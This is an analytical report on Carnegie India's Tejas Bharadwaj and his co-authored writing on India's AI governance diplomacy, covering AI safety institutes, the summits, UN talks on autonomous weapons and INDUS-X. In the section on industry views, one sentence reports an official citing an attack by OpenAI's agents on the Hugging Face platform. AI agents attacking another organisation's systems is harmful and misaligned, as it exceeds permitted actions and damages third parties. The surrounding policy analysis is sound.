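# Tejas Bharadwaj on India's role in international AI governance cooperation

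## Who Tejas Bharadwaj is and where India discusses AI rules

Tejas Bharadwaj is a senior research analyst at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. He writes on military AI, defence technology, cybersecurity and space policy. Since 2024 he has also published a few texts, mostly with colleagues, on how India should work with other governments on rules for AI.

No single organisation makes those rules. Governments discuss them at a series of AI summits that moves from country to country, in several United Nations bodies, and in smaller groups such as the G20. India takes part in nearly all of these, so it has to decide where to put its effort and what to ask for. Most of Bharadwaj's writing on AI relates to one of those two decisions.

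### From space law to AI

Bharadwaj studied law at the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies in Dehradun, and his early work was in space law. In 2020 the International Institute of Space Law gave him an award for a paper on protecting dark skies from satellite constellations, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Tejas Bharadwaj*. From 2020 to 2023 he co-led a team on space sustainability and wrote a report on how states carry out the UN's guidelines on the subject. Those guidelines are voluntary, and each government decides how to apply them. His work on weapons also features this model, in which states agree on principles first and leave binding law for later.

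Civilian AI governance is a sideline for Bharadwaj. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Tejas Bharadwaj*, lists his other fields as AI in the military domain, defence technology partnerships and cybersecurity policy. An older version also listed export controls between the United States and India.

Bharadwaj works in the technology and society programme at Carnegie India, which opened in 2016 as part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie India's other two programmes cover political economy and security studies. Bharadwaj is also on the team that convenes the Global Technology Summit, Carnegie India's main annual event. Carnegie India organises the summit with India's Ministry of External Affairs, which conducts the diplomacy he writes about.

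Carnegie India also helped prepare for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. In November 2025 it held a closed-door dialogue with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) and another Indian think tank, the Observer Research Foundation. India's IT ministry designated the dialogue an official pre-summit event. A month later Carnegie India ran another official pre-summit event, with the Ministry of External Affairs. It was also a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on economic growth and social good, as two of Bharadwaj's colleagues disclose in a footnote to their essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

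This means he has a working relationship with officials whose choices he assesses, but it doesn't show that the government steers what he writes. Carnegie says it takes no institutional positions on public policy. When he finds an Indian position convincing, the strength of his case depends on the reasons he gives.

### What he has written

These are the relevant texts and interviews, in order of date:

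- **26 February 2024.** Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain India's position on weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention (LAWS). Charukeshi Bhatt is a research analyst at Carnegie India. The essay belongs to a series on discussions at the eighth Global Technology Summit.
- **18 June 2024.** Kumar and Bharadwaj (2024), in *One Year of the INDUS-X*, review the India-U.S. Defence Acceleration Ecosystem, a scheme of 2023 that links the two countries' defence start-ups, investors and universities. Ajay Kumar was India's defence secretary from August 2019 to October 2022.
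- **28 June 2024.** Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, consider whether India needs such an institute, a usually state-backed body that tests AI models and advises government on their risks. Amlan Mohanty is a former Carnegie India fellow who works on AI, privacy and platform regulation.
- **30 August 2024.** Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, return to the weapons question at greater length.
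- **30 April 2025.** Bharadwaj and Samson (2025), in *Securing Space*, discuss space cooperation between India and the United States. This is a podcast: Bharadwaj hosts, and Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, is the guest.
- **30 April 2026.** Bharadwaj's essay "The AI Safety Journey From Bletchley to Delhi" follows the treatment of safety through four AI summits. It is a chapter of *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues.
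- **7 May 2026.** Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega (2026), in *Space Security in the Age of AI*, talk about AI in satellites and the law that applies to it. He again hosts, and Almudena Azcárate Ortega, a space lawyer at the Secure World Foundation, answers. Carnegie published a condensed version in July.

The April 2026 essay is the only piece on AI governance that Bharadwaj wrote alone. He has also written alone on other subjects, including India's cybersecurity administration and the failure of an Indian satellite launcher in January 2026. Readers can't tell which author supplied which argument in the co-written pieces, so the views in them belong to both. The interviews are even weaker evidence of his views, because the answers are the guests' own and his questions show only what interests him.

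### The AI summits

Bharadwaj's work on civilian AI has most closely followed the youngest of these forums, the AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Ten countries and the EU proposed an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Paris summit in February 2025 widened the agenda to public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. The New Delhi summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was about using AI for development. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit.

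The Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South, the developing countries for which India often claims to speak. Delegates came from over 100 countries, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The summits are not based on a treaty, and each host has reshaped the agenda. A government that wants to change what the summits discuss therefore has a strong reason to volunteer as host.

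### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership, and it deals with AI in several places at once. The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states exchange views. Neither can bind a government. One member of the panel is Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who also co-chaired the Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. Ravindran discusses that summit with one of Bharadwaj's colleagues in a podcast, Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*

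Countries discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018. Bharadwaj has written more about it than about any other forum.

Two sets of UN bodies handle space issues, and Azcárate Ortega explained to Bharadwaj that they divide the work by intent. A committee in Vienna handles the peaceful uses of space, including hazards such as debris and solar radiation. The disarmament bodies, including the First Committee of the General Assembly, handle deliberate attempts to disrupt or destroy satellites. She said AI has rarely come up in the disarmament bodies so far.

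In *AI in Outer Space*, a condensed interview (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026), Bharadwaj asks Azcárate Ortega whether the existing space treaties are enough for AI or whether states need new ones. She compares the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to a constitution, because its principles still apply but other instruments have to supply the detail. She thinks binding and non-binding rules can advance side by side, and that one can prepare the way for the other.

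Liability is harder. The law imposes absolute liability for damage on Earth, so nobody has to prove fault. For damage in orbit someone does, which is difficult when one company operates the satellite and another operates the AI that helps steer it. Azcárate Ortega gave the example of an attacker who feeds the steering software false data, moving the satellite into the path of the debris it was meant to avoid. She knew of no documented case.

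Bharadwaj's remarks in the podcast are brief. He said that people find collision avoidance overwhelming and hand part of it to AI, but cannot see how such a system reaches its decisions. He worried that one of those decisions might lead to escalation. He did not say which forum should deal with this, but Azcárate Ortega welcomed the UN's move from closed expert groups of up to twenty-five states to a working group that any member state can join. Bharadwaj does not necessarily share her preference, since on autonomous weapons he and Bhatt defend the GGE against a move to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

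### GPAI, the G20 and the Quad

Three smaller groups also discuss AI. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which supports expert work on the responsible use of AI, began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India. Its members share the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019: inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability.

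India later chaired GPAI and hosted its December 2023 summit in New Delhi, where ministers made AI in agriculture a new priority. In July 2024, members meeting in New Delhi agreed to merge GPAI's work with the OECD's work on AI. At the start of 2026, GPAI is therefore part of a larger OECD programme. India is not an OECD member, so the merger lets it take part in AI discussions that it could not otherwise join.

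The G20 brings together nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. At Osaka in 2019, its leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles taken directly from the OECD text. India held the presidency in 2023, and at the New Delhi summit that September the leaders reaffirmed those principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that also takes account of the risks.

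That added little on AI itself. India focused more that year on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that it had built at home and wanted others to adopt. Its larger gain was in international standing. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that many observers credit the presidency with strengthening India's role as a bridge between the Global North and the Global South. The institute says the Delhi AI summit was framed the same way.

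New G20 rules on AI look unlikely in 2026, while the United States holds the group's presidency. Bharadwaj reports in his chapter of the Carnegie Endowment collection that the American delegation at the Delhi summit strongly disagreed with any mechanism for global governance of AI.

The Quad, made up of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, has no treaty or secretariat. *Summary of Quad AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says all four members are among the world's ten largest producers of AI research and describes their technology cooperation as a counter to China's "techno-authoritarian model". In 2021 the four leaders issued joint principles on how to design, develop, govern and use technology. In 2024 they announced a research programme on AI and robotics for farming. These shared principles and joint projects fall some way short of common rules for AI.

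India was due to host the Quad's leaders in 2025, but the meeting did not take place that year. Stalled trade talks and a sudden rise in American visa fees had strained relations between New Delhi and Washington, and a podcast featuring Rushali Saha of the United States Studies Centre discussed whether the group was starting to drift. India had already been building bilateral ties alongside its work in the Quad. The Diplomat (2024) expected it to keep expanding those ties in education and skills even as the Quad's fellowship programme gained momentum.

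Bharadwaj has written almost nothing about any of the three groups. The June 2024 safety institute essay has one sentence that lists the G20, GPAI, the G7 and the UN as places where governments adopted principles for safe AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The G20 actually adopted its principles three years before that launch. Bharadwaj and Mohanty do not say what the principles contain, or whether India should put more work into either the G20 or GPAI.

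The Quad comes up twice, but not in connection with AI rules. Kumar and Bharadwaj mention its science fellowship as a model for a similar scheme under INDUS-X, and the notes to the podcast with Samson refer to the group as a setting for cooperation in space. No text by Bharadwaj on AI cooperation within the Quad has been found. In their June 2024 essay, he and Mohanty focused on a newer arrangement, the network of AI safety institutes that had emerged from Seoul the month before.

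## The 2024 case for an Indian AI safety institute

At the Seoul summit, India joined a ministerial statement that endorsed AI safety institutes, but it had no institute of its own and was not among the governments proposing a network of them. In their essay, published five weeks later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj read India's support for the statement as a sign of "political appetite" for a national institute.

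AI safety institutes let governments test models for themselves. Before the Bletchley summit, companies usually briefed officials on the dangers of their most capable models, so governments depended on what the companies chose to tell them. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing. Britain set up an institute to build its own testing capacity, which had tested five models by the time of the essay. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed.

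### Four models and a network

Mohanty and Bharadwaj compare four of these bodies. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. Singapore gave the job to the Digital Trust Centre, which already existed at Nanyang Technological University. The EU's AI Office acts as its safety institute and has legal powers under the AI Act. The British institute has no regulatory powers, so it needs companies to cooperate.

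Mohanty and Bharadwaj don't say in the essay which of these models India should copy, although their argument depends on the choice. They hope an institute will help keep regulation light, but a body with the AI Office's powers would itself be a regulator. Their reasoning fits the other three models better.

The network was meant to connect these bodies. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding statement of intent at Seoul. They planned to develop best practices, share testing resources, exchange findings and jointly monitor particular harms and incidents.

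Mohanty and Bharadwaj consider it a key measure of the network's success whether the institutes' frameworks are interoperable, meaning similar enough for one institute to use another's results. Interoperability is hard to achieve when one institute is part of a standards body, another is part of a university and a third has the power to enforce the law. Without it, members can't easily compare findings, and a developer may have to repeat much the same test in several countries. An Indian institute would also be less useful to Indian companies, because foreign customers would have little reason to rely on its tests.

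### Safety in India's AI mission

Mohanty and Bharadwaj begin their case for an Indian institute with domestic policy. Safety is the seventh pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, and they say it is also central to the debate on regulation. Work on Indian safety tools was already under way, and they thought an institute could give it expertise and institutional backing.

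The premise is true, but it doesn't show that India needed an institute. In December 2024, when no institute existed, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had already selected projects on subjects such as explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. A place among seven pillars is also little evidence of priority. In September 2026 the IT ministry's message was that India had no reason to slow down and would focus on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The newspaper's sources added that the government was concerned about safety and that AI incidents already had to be reported.

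### What industry would gain

Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support an institute because testing capacity could "help counteract burdensome regulation" and make Indian systems interoperable with foreign markets. They don't explain how testing would counteract regulation. Presumably a government that can measure a model's risks has less need for broad precautionary rules.

They cite no company that had said it wanted an institute. Less than three months later, Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, reported doubts in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) after speaking to people in industry, government and civil society. Some industry representatives and policymakers asked whether an institute would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation". Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, an account of a roundtable held by the law firm Ikigai Law, lists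 industry leaders among the idea's supporters. Both accounts could be right if companies wanted a body that tests but feared one that regulates. That possibility makes the essay's failure to choose a model a more serious gap.

India has since moved closer to regulating AI. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a draft paper on AI regulation within thirty days and said industry would play a key role, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The ministry missed that deadline, citing developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports.

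This doesn't refute Mohanty and Bharadwaj, since the eventual rules may be light and India had built little of the testing capacity that could have made a difference. But some of the pressure for rules came from events that an Indian institute could hardly have influenced. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for proper regulation and guardrails after pointing to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that some industry experts also wanted binding rules alongside voluntary ones. Companies may therefore have less interest in preventing regulation than Mohanty and Bharadwaj assumed.

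### A place in international discussions

Mohanty and Bharadwaj's last argument for an institute was diplomatic. India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined the Seoul ministerial statement, and they said an institute would keep it involved, including at the next summit in France.

However, India had taken part in both summits without an institute, and it announced its own less than two weeks before the Paris summit opened, so a government evidently doesn't need one to attend. The argument is stronger for technical work, because a country with no testers has no results to share and little basis for questioning other countries' methods. Mohanty and Bharadwaj's premise seems stronger than it is because they don't distinguish between attending summits and taking part in technical work.

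### The request and the gaps

After making this case, Mohanty and Bharadwaj asked only that the government bring the interested parties together for a "strategic dialogue" on whether India needed an institute.

The IT ministry had begun consulting by October 2024, according to Mondaq. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) summarises reports from that month that the planned institute would develop standards, identify risks, share information with other countries and produce evaluation toolkits for Indian industry. In December the government told the Rajya Sabha that it had held a session on the institute's framework, scope and operating model with industry, academia, civil society and international bodies. The government seems to have moved fairly quickly from whether India needed an institute to how it would work. India had more or less the dialogue that the essay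 requested within six months, though there is no evidence that the essay prompted it.

The essay doesn't discuss the institute's budget, staff or powers. It also doesn't explain how an Indian institute would get access to the most capable models, which foreign companies own.

It also leaves out what India would contribute to the network. An obvious answer would have been languages, where India could have offered a great deal of experience. One of the network's later joint tests evaluated language models across the world's languages, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. Members have since agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains.

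The largest gap is that Mohanty and Bharadwaj never say whether the institute they recommend would get India into the network they describe.

### Chaudhuri's "India way"

The supporters Chaudhuri spoke to thought that an institute on India's own terms might encourage other developing countries to follow, and might stop the Global North from writing the norms alone. Some sceptics suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

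In response, he set aside the existing models. He pointed to digital public infrastructure, where India had found a "third way" between the American and European approaches by building privacy protection into the code of its systems. An Indian safety body could likewise be a place for innovation, perhaps at a leading technology university, with links to groups already working on AI. It need not be called an institute. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there with Germans and Americans on AI uses in farming, water or health. They would have cheap computing power and could adapt open-source language models with data from India and similar countries. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

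Chaudhuri's plan deals better than Mohanty and Bharadwaj's with industry's fear of a new regulator, but it has a weakness theirs does not: most of the work he describes is development. Adapting a language model for farmers does not show whether the model is safe. A body that mainly did such work would have few test results to exchange with the network, which Chaudhuri himself expects to shape global approaches to AI safety. He calls his ideas "loose thoughts", so it would be unfair to expect a full design.

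### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. It was meant to help researchers and developers produce tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a government notice. The ministry named eight projects at the same time, as LatestLY's *IndiaAI Safety Institute Launched by MeitY Under IndiaAI Mission* reports.

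A second call for proposals covered watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. Universities, research bodies, start-ups and companies could all apply, according to *India Takes the Lead* by IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the mission. The official magazine New India Samachar (2026) says the institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central body connects academia, start-ups, industry and government.

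This arrangement partly matches each Carnegie India essay. It spreads the work across existing institutions, as Chaudhuri suggested, but its subjects are closer to the safety tools that Mohanty and Bharadwaj had in mind. It looks least like the British model, in which a government team tests frontier AI itself.

It is less clear how far the institute exists as an organisation. In March 2026 New India Samachar described it as already working. In October Business Standard reported Shrivastava as saying that thirteen projects were in place and that the mission would add more after the institute's "formal constitution". A few days earlier the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the government launched a funding programme in 2025 and has yet to give it a formal structure. However,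 Business Standard was paraphrasing Shrivastava, so the exact wording may not deserve much weight.

Progress has been slow, with five more projects in twenty months. Mayank Vatsa, who researches AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, told the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard set of tests for comparing models. This matters because the 2024 essay's arguments about regulation and foreign markets both assume that India can test AI systems well.

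### The network without India

The network's membership changed before its first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but in September 2024 the United States announced that Kenya would be the final member at that stage, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Signing at Seoul was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. Kenya's inclusion also showed that a developing country could join. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had presented a future Indian institute as the first in the Global South and a bridge between richer and poorer countries, but Kenya joined the network and India did not.

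Nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, the results included a joint mission statement, a first round of shared testing and over $11 million for research on synthetic content.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. Members want different things from the work. Britain talks about trust and adoption, while the United States wants practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence",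 according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The narrower purpose suits the test Mohanty and Bharadwaj set. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, use settings and scoring that make results comparable, and bring out a model's full abilities. This is real progress towards interoperability. But governments that share a method have not necessarily agreed to accept each other's results, which an Indian company selling abroad would need them to do.

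India does not appear to be a member of the network. The list that UK AISI published in July 2026 still has only the nine countries and the EU that launched it, and there is no sign that India has joined since. The network had nonetheless planned to meet at the summit India hosted in Delhi in February.

Neither side has given a public reason. The institute's unfinished status may be an obstacle, or India may not have asked. Reluctance to join U.S.-led groups is a less convincing explanation. In November 2026, India signed a U.S.-led declaration on protecting AI technologies, infrastructure and supply chains, alongside Australia and eight other countries, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

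Indian officials still want to take part in discussing safety rules. After the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava said the two countries should not settle the rules alone, Business Standard reports. He argued that India should be included because it is a leader of the Global South. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had hoped India could also point to its expertise in testing.

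## Military AI: the choice of UN forum and the partnership with the United States

India has a stronger position on autonomous weapons than on AI testing. It belongs to the main forum, the GGE, and wants the discussion to stay there. In February 2024 Bharadwaj and Bhatt called that preference "convincing". Six months later they discussed the probable reasons for it at greater length. India has stated some of these reasons itself, and Bharadwaj and Bhatt inferred the others.

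### How the GGE works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, and its parties can add more. In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss what lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are and how the laws of war apply to them.

All parties to the treaty, 128 by late 2026, can take part in the GGE. Observer states, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend, but only the parties make decisions. The GGE is therefore more open than the closed expert groups on space.

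Under the consensus rule, a single objection defeats a proposal. The group can recommend a text but cannot make law. The parties to the convention would then have to agree to negotiate a protocol, and each government would decide whether to join it.

In 2019 the group issued eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force. They affirm that the laws of war apply in full to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and they also cover accountability, risk reduction and technological innovation.

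By 2023 many countries had moved towards a two-tier approach, which France, Germany and five other European countries had proposed a year earlier. Under this approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would regulate the rest. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would presumably be banned. A system that fires only at incoming missiles might remain legal, with limits on where and for how long it operates.

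The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as a LAWS, and Bhatt and Bharadwaj show that governments' definitions differed widely. China's 2018 definition covered only fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Russia's definition described weapons that do not yet exist. A group of mostly Latin American countries included any weapon that identifies and engages targets without human intervention. Under the Chinese or Russian definition, a ban would affect almost none of the weapons that armies use today.

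### Why Bharadwaj and Bhatt find India's preference convincing

The first reason given for preferring the GGE is expertise. The General Assembly has 193 members and is more inclusive, but the GGE brings together people who know the technology, the law and military practice. The second reason is that the GGE already has principles, annual reports and a long list of proposed definitions, and a new process might have to start again.

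They also point out that the countries developing these weapons, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Japan and Australia, support the GGE. A treaty without them would mainly bind countries that have no such weapons. Bharadwaj and Bhatt share India's concern that parallel processes would produce conflicting rules.

The presence of the major military powers is the most persuasive of these reasons, because no other forum can easily reproduce it. The accumulated work is a weaker reason, since diplomats in another forum could use the GGE's documents.

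Bhatt and Bharadwaj add that General Assembly resolutions often have no binding effect. That is true, but it's an odd objection, because India itself wants a non-binding declaration before any treaty.

India also argues that existing law is sufficient because it regulates the effects of weapons, whatever the technology. Bharadwaj and Bhatt illustrate this with the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans one harmful use but does not ban other military lasers. The example supports their view that rules should target uses. It is weaker evidence that existing law is enough, since states thought they needed a new protocol.

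### India's votes in the General Assembly

In late 2023 Austria proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It requested a report from the Secretary-General on governments' views and added the subject to the next year's agenda. India voted against it, arguing that it would duplicate the GGE's work.

Bhatt and Bharadwaj give the result as 152 in favour, five against and eleven abstentions. The voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists only four votes against, from Belarus, India, Mali and Russia. The error probably comes from an earlier vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where five countries opposed the draft, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Niger voted against the draft in that committee but abstained in December.

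The authors' reasons explain why India prefers the GGE, but not fully why it voted no. The United States, Australia and South Korea all told the First Committee that the GGE should remain the central forum (UN General Assembly First Committee, *28th meeting*, 2023). All three still voted for the resolution, and the Americans thought the Secretary-General's report it requested could help the group. South Africa abstained on the paragraph requesting the report but supported the resolution as a whole.

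India has since softened its votes. It abstained on the 2024 resolution, again objecting to duplication, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2024). In November 2025 it voted in favour in the First Committee and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. But it repeated that the convention is the appropriate forum, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025). India seems to have concluded that it can defend the GGE without opposing every discussion elsewhere, which is roughly what Washington did in 2023.

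### The Global South

Bhatt and Bharadwaj write that developing countries led most of the initiatives outside the GGE. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent treaty negotiations in the Belén Communiqué of 2023. Caribbean states made a similar call that year, and West African states did so in 2024. India took part in none of these three initiatives.

This is in tension with India's claim to speak for the Global South. In the December 2023 vote, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka supported the resolution that India opposed, as did Brazil and South Africa.

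Bhatt and Bharadwaj add that some of the outside initiatives came from countries with little capacity to build LAWS. Such countries would give up less by accepting a ban, but they may also have more reason to fear the weapons. Egypt told the First Committee that the GGE had made minimal progress because some states believed they could keep absolute dominance in the field and so resisted fair rules. Bhatt and Bharadwaj do not discuss how India's position might harm its standing among developing countries.

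Their account of India's own plans helps explain why it accepts that drawback. They call autonomous systems a crucial military priority, useful on remote borders and in places where an enemy has cut communications. However, most of their examples are less controversial than LAWS, such as an uncrewed aircraft that India sent to assess a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea. A country can use such aircraft for surveillance without letting them choose whom to attack, so these examples show a need for autonomy but not necessarily lethal autonomy.

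### A political declaration before a treaty

India considers a treaty premature. It supports a politically binding instrument with no legal force, based on the eleven principles. Governments would then turn this commitment into national policies and rules.

Bhatt and Bharadwaj defend this as a trade-off between compliance and participation. States are more likely to obey a binding treaty once they have joined, but fewer will join while they disagree about what it covers. If the major military powers stay out, the stricter text may achieve less than a weaker one they accept. Bhatt and Bharadwaj also hope an early agreement would reduce complaints about the GGE's lack of results and build momentum towards a new protocol.

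India also argues that a definition of LAWS must come first, citing the UN convention on terrorism that it proposed in 1996. States have still not adopted that convention because they cannot agree on what "international terrorism" means. But the same history suggests that insisting on a definition first can delay an agreement for decades.

The paper's precedent for a political declaration comes from space law. The UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space drafted a declaration of principles, which the General Assembly adopted in 1963. States agreed on the Outer Space Treaty four years later, which shows that a non-binding text can quickly lead to a binding one.

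The precedent is less helpful to their argument about the forum, because the General Assembly adopted the 1963 declaration. Agreement was also easier to reach then. In her interview with Bharadwaj, Azcárate Ortega says the treaty was negotiated mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that agreement among 193 countries is much harder today. The GGE is smaller, but it still needs the consent of 128 parties, several of which are building the weapons.

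### What critics say about consensus

Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, which all want a treaty, object that deciding by consensus lets the states developing autonomous weapons block one. Bharadwaj and Bhatt report this criticism but answer it only indirectly, by arguing that rules need the support of the major military powers. The critics reply that those powers have no reason to agree to rules while they can keep negotiating and developing the weapons.

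The critics already had evidence in 2021, when the convention's review conference ended without progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked steps towards binding rules. India has its own interest in the matter, as it is among the countries investing heavily in military AI, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024).

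### The GGE's report and the 2026 review conference

From 2024 the GGE had the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its provisional *Rolling text* of December 2025 describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That is much closer to the Latin American definition than to the Chinese or Russian one.

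Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than seventy states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The GGE's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the Dutch foreign minister said 128 states had reached agreement, although campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

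This was a success for the approach Bharadwaj and Bhatt defended. The group they described in 2024 could not agree on what it was discussing, but two years later it had a common text, with the major military powers taking part.

At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, but failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it negatively.

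The two decisions support different sides. The GGE can produce a text that rival military powers accept, as Bharadwaj and Bhatt expected. But its consensus rule also allowed a few governments to stop the others from negotiating a treaty, as the critics had warned. Bharadwaj and Bhatt had also suggested that the GGE's existing work could speed up a legal instrument, which the Secretary-General wanted by 2026. That deadline has passed, and the GGE hasn't produced the political declaration that India preferred either, though its new mandate still allows for such a declaration.

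### Military AI beyond weapons

Armed forces also use AI for logistics, training, simulation and command, and most of this falls outside the GGE's work. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which covers these wider uses and includes companies and researchers. The United States launched a separate political declaration on military AI at the summit. Bhatt and Bharadwaj report that India endorsed neither the summit's call to action nor the American declaration.

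India's case for the GGE doesn't fully explain why it stayed out of both texts. A declaration on logistics or training software overlaps little with the work of a group on autonomous weapons, and both texts were non-binding, the form of agreement India says it prefers. Bharadwaj notes India's absence but offers no separate explanation. India may have disliked joining a text that others had written, or wanted to keep its options open while its forces were still deciding how to use AI.

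In December 2025 the UN General Assembly also took up the wider subject, adopting a resolution that convenes informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. A UN summary lists five countries against, including the United States and Russia, and five abstentions. India is in neither group, so it either voted for the resolution or did not vote.

### AI in orbit

Bharadwaj took up military AI again in *AI in Outer Space*, his 2026 interview with Azcárate Ortega. She expects the subject to come up in the UN working group on preventing an arms race in space, which has so far given priority to jamming, cyberattacks and close approaches between satellites.

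She asks diplomats to combine UN talks, which remain essential, with regional discussions that help smaller states prepare for them. Governments then have to apply at home what they agree abroad. She also wants more careful language. Calling satellite manoeuvres "dogfighting" suggests fast combat, although most movements in orbit are slow and predictable, and the word can alarm a rival.

She distinguishes two forms of human control. A person "in the loop" takes part at every step of a decision, while a person "on the loop" supervises from further away. She thinks a tense situation such as an imminent collision may require at least a person on the loop, because a generative AI system works from information it already has and cannot improvise as people can. This is more specific than anything in the LAWS articles, which report disagreements over human control but propose no standard. Bharadwaj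 does not say whether he accepts her standard.

### INDUS-X

India's cooperation with Washington is mostly about building military technology and less about setting rules. The two governments launched INDUS-X in June 2023 under iCET, their initiative on critical and emerging technologies. An earlier 2012 scheme had struggled with American limits on technology transfer and with procedures on both sides. INDUS-X was meant to avoid these problems by going beyond talks between governments.

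Kumar and Bharadwaj reviewed its first year. The two countries' defence innovation agencies had run joint challenges, in which companies compete to solve a military problem. The first two were on maritime surveillance and undersea communications, and the next round was to be on surveillance from space. Prizes were up to 15 million rupees in India and $150,000 in the United States, and the companies generally kept their technology. The first year also included university workshops, three training sessions for start-ups, and a consortium to help companies access test facilities.

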